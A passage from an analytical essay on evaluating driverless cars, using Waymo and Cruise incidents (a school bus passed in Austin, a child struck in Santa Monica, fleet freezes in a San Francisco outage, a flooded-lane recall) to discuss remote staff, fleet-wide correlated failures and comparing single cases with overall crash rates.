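One of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order changes, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop for a school bus. The software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while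 its stop arms were still out.

The November update had stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way, but that would not prevent this failure. A track test of the car alone would not have found it either. Testers would have to examine the remote staff as well, for example by showing them recorded scenes and counting their mistakes. They would also want to know what the agent could see and how quickly an answer was needed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

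Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. This supports Waymo's point that people often break the rule, though it doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between that car and the one ahead. She had minor injuries.

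Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the model is right, the software responded very well once she appeared.

But the comparison begins when the danger becomes visible, so it does not test whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a school at drop-off time. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about as much distance as braking from 16 mph to a stop, so if the car had approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before it reached her.

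NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the time and place. If it wasn't, scenario tests that set the car's speed in advance can't detect that kind of fault. An examiner in the passenger seat might well notice it, and a track test in which the software chooses its own speed past a school might well reveal it.

### Faults shared by a whole fleet

Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. Waymo had permission to run a driverless service in the city. An examiner could easily include an unlit traffic light in a driving test, but one car waiting too long at a junction is only a nuisance, while many cars doing so at once can block whole streets.

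Testers would have to simulate the whole fleet with the lights out across the city to find this problem before deployment. If the vehicles can request help, the test should also include the remote staff, who might receive more requests than they could answer. San Francisco had an earlier warning in August 2023, when a long line of Cruise robotaxis stopped and clogged streets in the North Beach district.

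Shared software changes the risk because it can make many vehicles fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1% chance of stalling at a junction on any given day, and that their mistakes are independent. About ten will stall on an average day, and more than 20 will stall on fewer than one day in 500. Suppose instead that 1,000 robotaxis run the same software and stall only when a particular situation affects the whole city, which happens on one day in 100. The average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 stall on the same day.

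Human errors are not completely independent, as the five drivers who passed the bus in Austin show. But people differ in experience and attention, so one weakness rarely affects all of them in the same way. A failure rate per mile does not distinguish between the two cases in the example, so an authority also needs to know how many vehicles could fail together.

The same property makes repairs much faster. Waymo reached every affected vehicle in 12 days, whereas no authority could retrain all of Austin's drivers that quickly. But software releases can spread faults just as widely. Waymo deployed the August release broadly only in mid-September, and the first violation it later linked to the fault was on 22 September. A gradual release limits how many vehicles have a new fault, but it helps engineers catch the fault early only if the fault shows up while few vehicles are running the release.

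A company can also reduce the danger before it has a complete repair. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, in effect shrinking the operational design domain (ODD). All affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall.

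Sivak and Schoettle wanted a driving test for self-driving vehicles to include flooded roads. Such a test might still have missed the fault if it used only slow streets, because the fault affected faster roads.

### Setting a single case against the overall rate

A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and can show how it arises, which is enough for engineers to start work on a repair and for testers to add a scenario. Such cases don't show how often the failure happens, because some are easier to discover than others. For instance, Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so violations there are more likely to become known than in a district without cameras.

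A single failure can still be a reason to look for others. When NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation, it had only one media report, about an incident in Atlanta. It reasoned that the fleet had probably done the same thing before, because it had driven over 100 million miles and was adding two million a week. Austin's records later confirmed that the Atlanta incident was not isolated.

Developers reply that people should judge a single failure against the overall record. Cruise's chief executive called the dragging "extremely rare" and cited the company's safety record to justify keeping the fleet on the road. Waymo answered questions about school buses partly by citing its low rate of injury crashes. The principle is sound. Human drivers also injure people and pass school buses, and an authority that withdrew every fleet after one failure might put more people at risk.

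But Cruise's record was too short to support the argument. The company said the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Human drivers would have injured about two pedestrians over that distance, based on the rates in Waymo's published comparison. One injury is therefore weak evidence that Cruise was safer than human drivers.

Waymo's crash record is much longer, but it doesn't reflect the school bus violations because none of them led to a collision. Judging Waymo on these violations requires comparing how often Waymos and human drivers pass a stopped school bus when they meet one.

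Waymo points out that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, against about two dozen by its own cars between August and January. Those five months are roughly half a school year, so the fair comparison is with about 5,000 human violations, of which two dozen is about 0.5%. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers could be right only if its cars made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met stopped school buses in Austin.

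An overall rate also pools many software versions, so it may stay good for millions of miles after a new release puts a fault in every car. Being safer than human drivers on average is a reason to keep a fleet running, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided to issue the recall.
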